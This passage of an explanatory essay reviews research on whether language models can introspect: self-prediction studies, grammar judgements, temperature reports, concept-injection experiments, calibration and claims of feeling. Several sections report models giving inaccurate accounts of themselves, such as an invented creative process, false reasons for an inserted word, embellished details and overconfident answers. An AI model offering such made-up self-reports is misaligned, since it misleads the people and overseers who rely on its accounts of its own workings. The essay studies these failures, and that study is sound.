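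Psychologists call it confabulation when people give a made-up account and sincerely believe it. The model's account of carrying the 1 is like the shoppers' reasons, because each is a plausible explanation that anyone might have offered. But people aren't always wrong about how they did something. Someone who adds 36 and 59 with a pencil and carries the 1 will probably remember doing it. The experiments give us a reason to distrust an explanation supported only by its plausibility, whether it comes from a person or a model.

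### Models that predict their own answers

If a report depends on something inside the model, the model should be able to report facts about itself that an outsider couldn't have guessed. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training models to predict features of their own answers. For example, a model read the words "Near the summits of Mount" and had to predict the second letter of its next word without first writing the continuation. If it would have continued with "Fuji", the right prediction was "u".

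A model might predict its own behavior well just by learning patterns from the training examples. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the first model's answers and had it make the same predictions.

| Model whose answers were to be predicted | Right when it predicted itself | Right when the other model predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

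Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model did, so GPT-4o's greater general ability can't explain the result. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from a Claude model to change its behaviour. GPT-4o got no further practice at predicting itself, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that when a model is asked for the second letter of the answer it would give, it works out the answer internally and then reads off the letter. This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer answers, such as the length of a reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no special insight into whether they would change their answer when someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama correctly predicted its own behaviour 74.5 per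 cent of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 76.5 per cent of the time.

The models needed thousands of training examples to do even this well. Before training, GPT-4o was right 32.6 per cent of the time, about the same as if it had always given the most common answer.

### Asking models about grammar

A model might also predict its own behavior better than a very different model could just because the two models differ. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by including nearly identical models, such as two trained the same way from different random starting points.

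In one study, researchers gave 21 models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and asked which was better English. They also measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence, which directly shows which one it would be more likely to write. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

The models usually picked the right sentence, whether Song and colleagues asked them directly or compared the probabilities they gave each sentence. But the strength of their preferences when asked was only weakly related to those probabilities, with correlations of at most 0.25. After the researchers accounted for how similar two models were, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the other model's. The result was the same when they asked which of two words should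 come next, even for random strings of words with no right answer.

So the models had learned a good deal of grammar, but asking them about it didn't directly reveal the knowledge they used in writing. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better. Unlike Binder and colleagues' models, theirs weren't specifically trained to predict themselves, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

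### Whether to call it introspection

Researchers disagree about how much a model has to do before its reports count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a modest definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report.

They give an example of a self-report that fails as introspection. Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included having "read the poem aloud several times". It couldn't have read anything aloud, so the description was most likely an imitation of what human poets say.

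Their other example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Gemini can't look up the setting. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, judged that the sentence was plain and factual, and concluded that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love "hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that its temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affected the sentence and the sentence led to the report.

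*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the sentence. In its experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than another model that saw the same text. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the style of the text misled the models, which generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the actual setting was.

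The objection seems right about the ordinary meaning of the word. If a man concludes from his diary that he was unhappy in March, he has learned something about himself, but his sister could have learned it by reading the same diary. Ryle would have given this distinction less weight, since he thought people judge themselves by much the same tests they use on others. For someone who only wants to know whether to trust a report, its accuracy matters more than what we call it. The stricter sense matters when there is no record that someone else could consult.

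### Concepts inserted into a model's activity

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of addition, tested whether a model could detect a change in its internal activity that it couldn't infer from the text of the conversation. He recorded the model's activity when it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that roughly stood for bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might be inserting a "thought", and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

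He counted a success only if the model said it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise it might have written about bread and inferred from its own text that the concept had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the models he tested, and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, none of the models in public use claimed to notice a thought. Inserting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

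A model like this is more reliable when it answers yes than when it answers no. Suppose a researcher inserts a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model detects it in 10 of those 50 and never gives a false alarm. All 10 of its yes answers are right, but 40 of its 90 no answers are wrong. In one of Lindsey's examples, the model denied noticing anything after he inserted "ocean", and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

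Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But if he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's internal activity from before that reply, it tended to answer that it had meant the word and to give a reason. This answer was wrong, like that of the man with the photograph, but it depended on the model's earlier internal activity as well as on the text.

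Two studies from 2026 examined what produces these reports. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen detected up to 54 per cent of insertions and Llama up to 32 per cent, depending on where in the network the concept was inserted, with no false alarms in 80 trials without an insertion. But neither model named the concept correctly more than 14 per cent of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" in three cases out of four.

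If the models could detect what the inserted thought was about, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice a real effect and then make up its cause.

The controls also make the detection look less impressive. With some insertions, the models were as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that they had. Even under conditions that favoured real detection, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it sometimes agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question, so a bias towards saying yes doesn't fully explain its answers, but a bare "yes" from such a model needs a lot of checking.

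*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to notice insertions to training in which models learn to prefer better answers to worse ones. Before that training, models that had only learned to predict text claimed to notice insertions about as often when there were none as when there were some. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity that makes the model Gemma refuse requests, it detected 64 per cent of insertions, up from 11 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. They suspect that training also teaches models to deny having thoughts and that this habit suppresses some true reports, so a chatbot's denials are weak evidence too.

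### Ten answers at 80 per cent

Forecasts of success are much easier to check. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 80 per cent. If eight are right, its confidence matches its success rate, but if five are right, it was overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Ten answers are too few to judge a model's calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that was 80 per cent confident in each answer would get eight right about 30 per cent of the time, and six or fewer about 12 per cent of the time. With 1,000 answers, the result would rarely differ from 80 per cent by more than three points by chance.

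A model can also be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gets 80 per cent of questions right and gives every answer 80 per cent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which answers to check. A more useful model would give some answers 99 per cent confidence and others 40 per cent, and be right at about those rates.

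Binder and colleagues describe earlier studies in which models learned, with some success, to predict whether they would answer a factual question correctly. There was some evidence that this skill carried over to new kinds of question. But models can also be badly overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions published in early 2025, the leading models got most answers wrong while usually claiming high confidence. The exam was built from questions that leading models had failed, so it was bound to make those models look worse than ordinary questions would. Newer models answer many more of the questions correctly, which would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if they were no better at judging themselves.

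Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism behind one kind of forecast. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Basketball", but for Michael Batkin it said that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. Features for "can't answer" were active by default, and known names suppressed them. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model made up answers for Batkin, including chess.

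In this case, the model's "I don't know" depended on something inside the model, as a good forecast should. But recognising a person's name is different from knowing the answer to a question about them, so a model that relied on recognition alone would be overconfident about familiar people.

Binder and colleagues measured a different kind of calibration. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second letter of its answer 70 per cent of the time. Training Llama on its own answers reduced its average error on a test like this from 23.0 points to 8.7, whereas training it on another model's answers reduced the error only to 21.3. This shows that Llama could predict what it would say, which is easier than predicting whether it would be right.

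### Claims to feel understanding

In some of Lindsey's trials, Claude Opus 4.1 added details after naming the inserted concept. When the concept was "constellations", it reported a "sudden awareness" of them, with Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly. Lindsey could confirm that the model had detected the insertion and named the concept correctly, but he couldn't check the vividness. He thinks such details may be embellishments.

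Better tools for inspecting models might not show whether a model feels anything when it reports understanding. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity that was present whenever a model sincerely reported that something felt clear. They could show that the reports depended on the pattern by inserting and removing it. They would still need to know whether the model felt anything when the pattern was active, and the reports were supposed to be the evidence for that.

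We rely on reports from people too, but people also have brains like ours. A model learned to talk about feelings from text that people wrote, so it could do this convincingly whether or not it felt anything.

Ethan Perez and Robert Long propose training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, and then asking the same models about their experiences. If accuracy in the first kind of answer carried over to the second, we would have some reason to believe the second. Comșa and Shanahan object that it is unclear what ability would carry over, and that we might be left with a mysterious faculty whose reports we couldn't connect to any particular state. The evidence so far gives their objection some support. When Binder and colleagues tested their self-predicting models on other questions about themselves, most of which were also checkable, the models did no better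 overall than before training.
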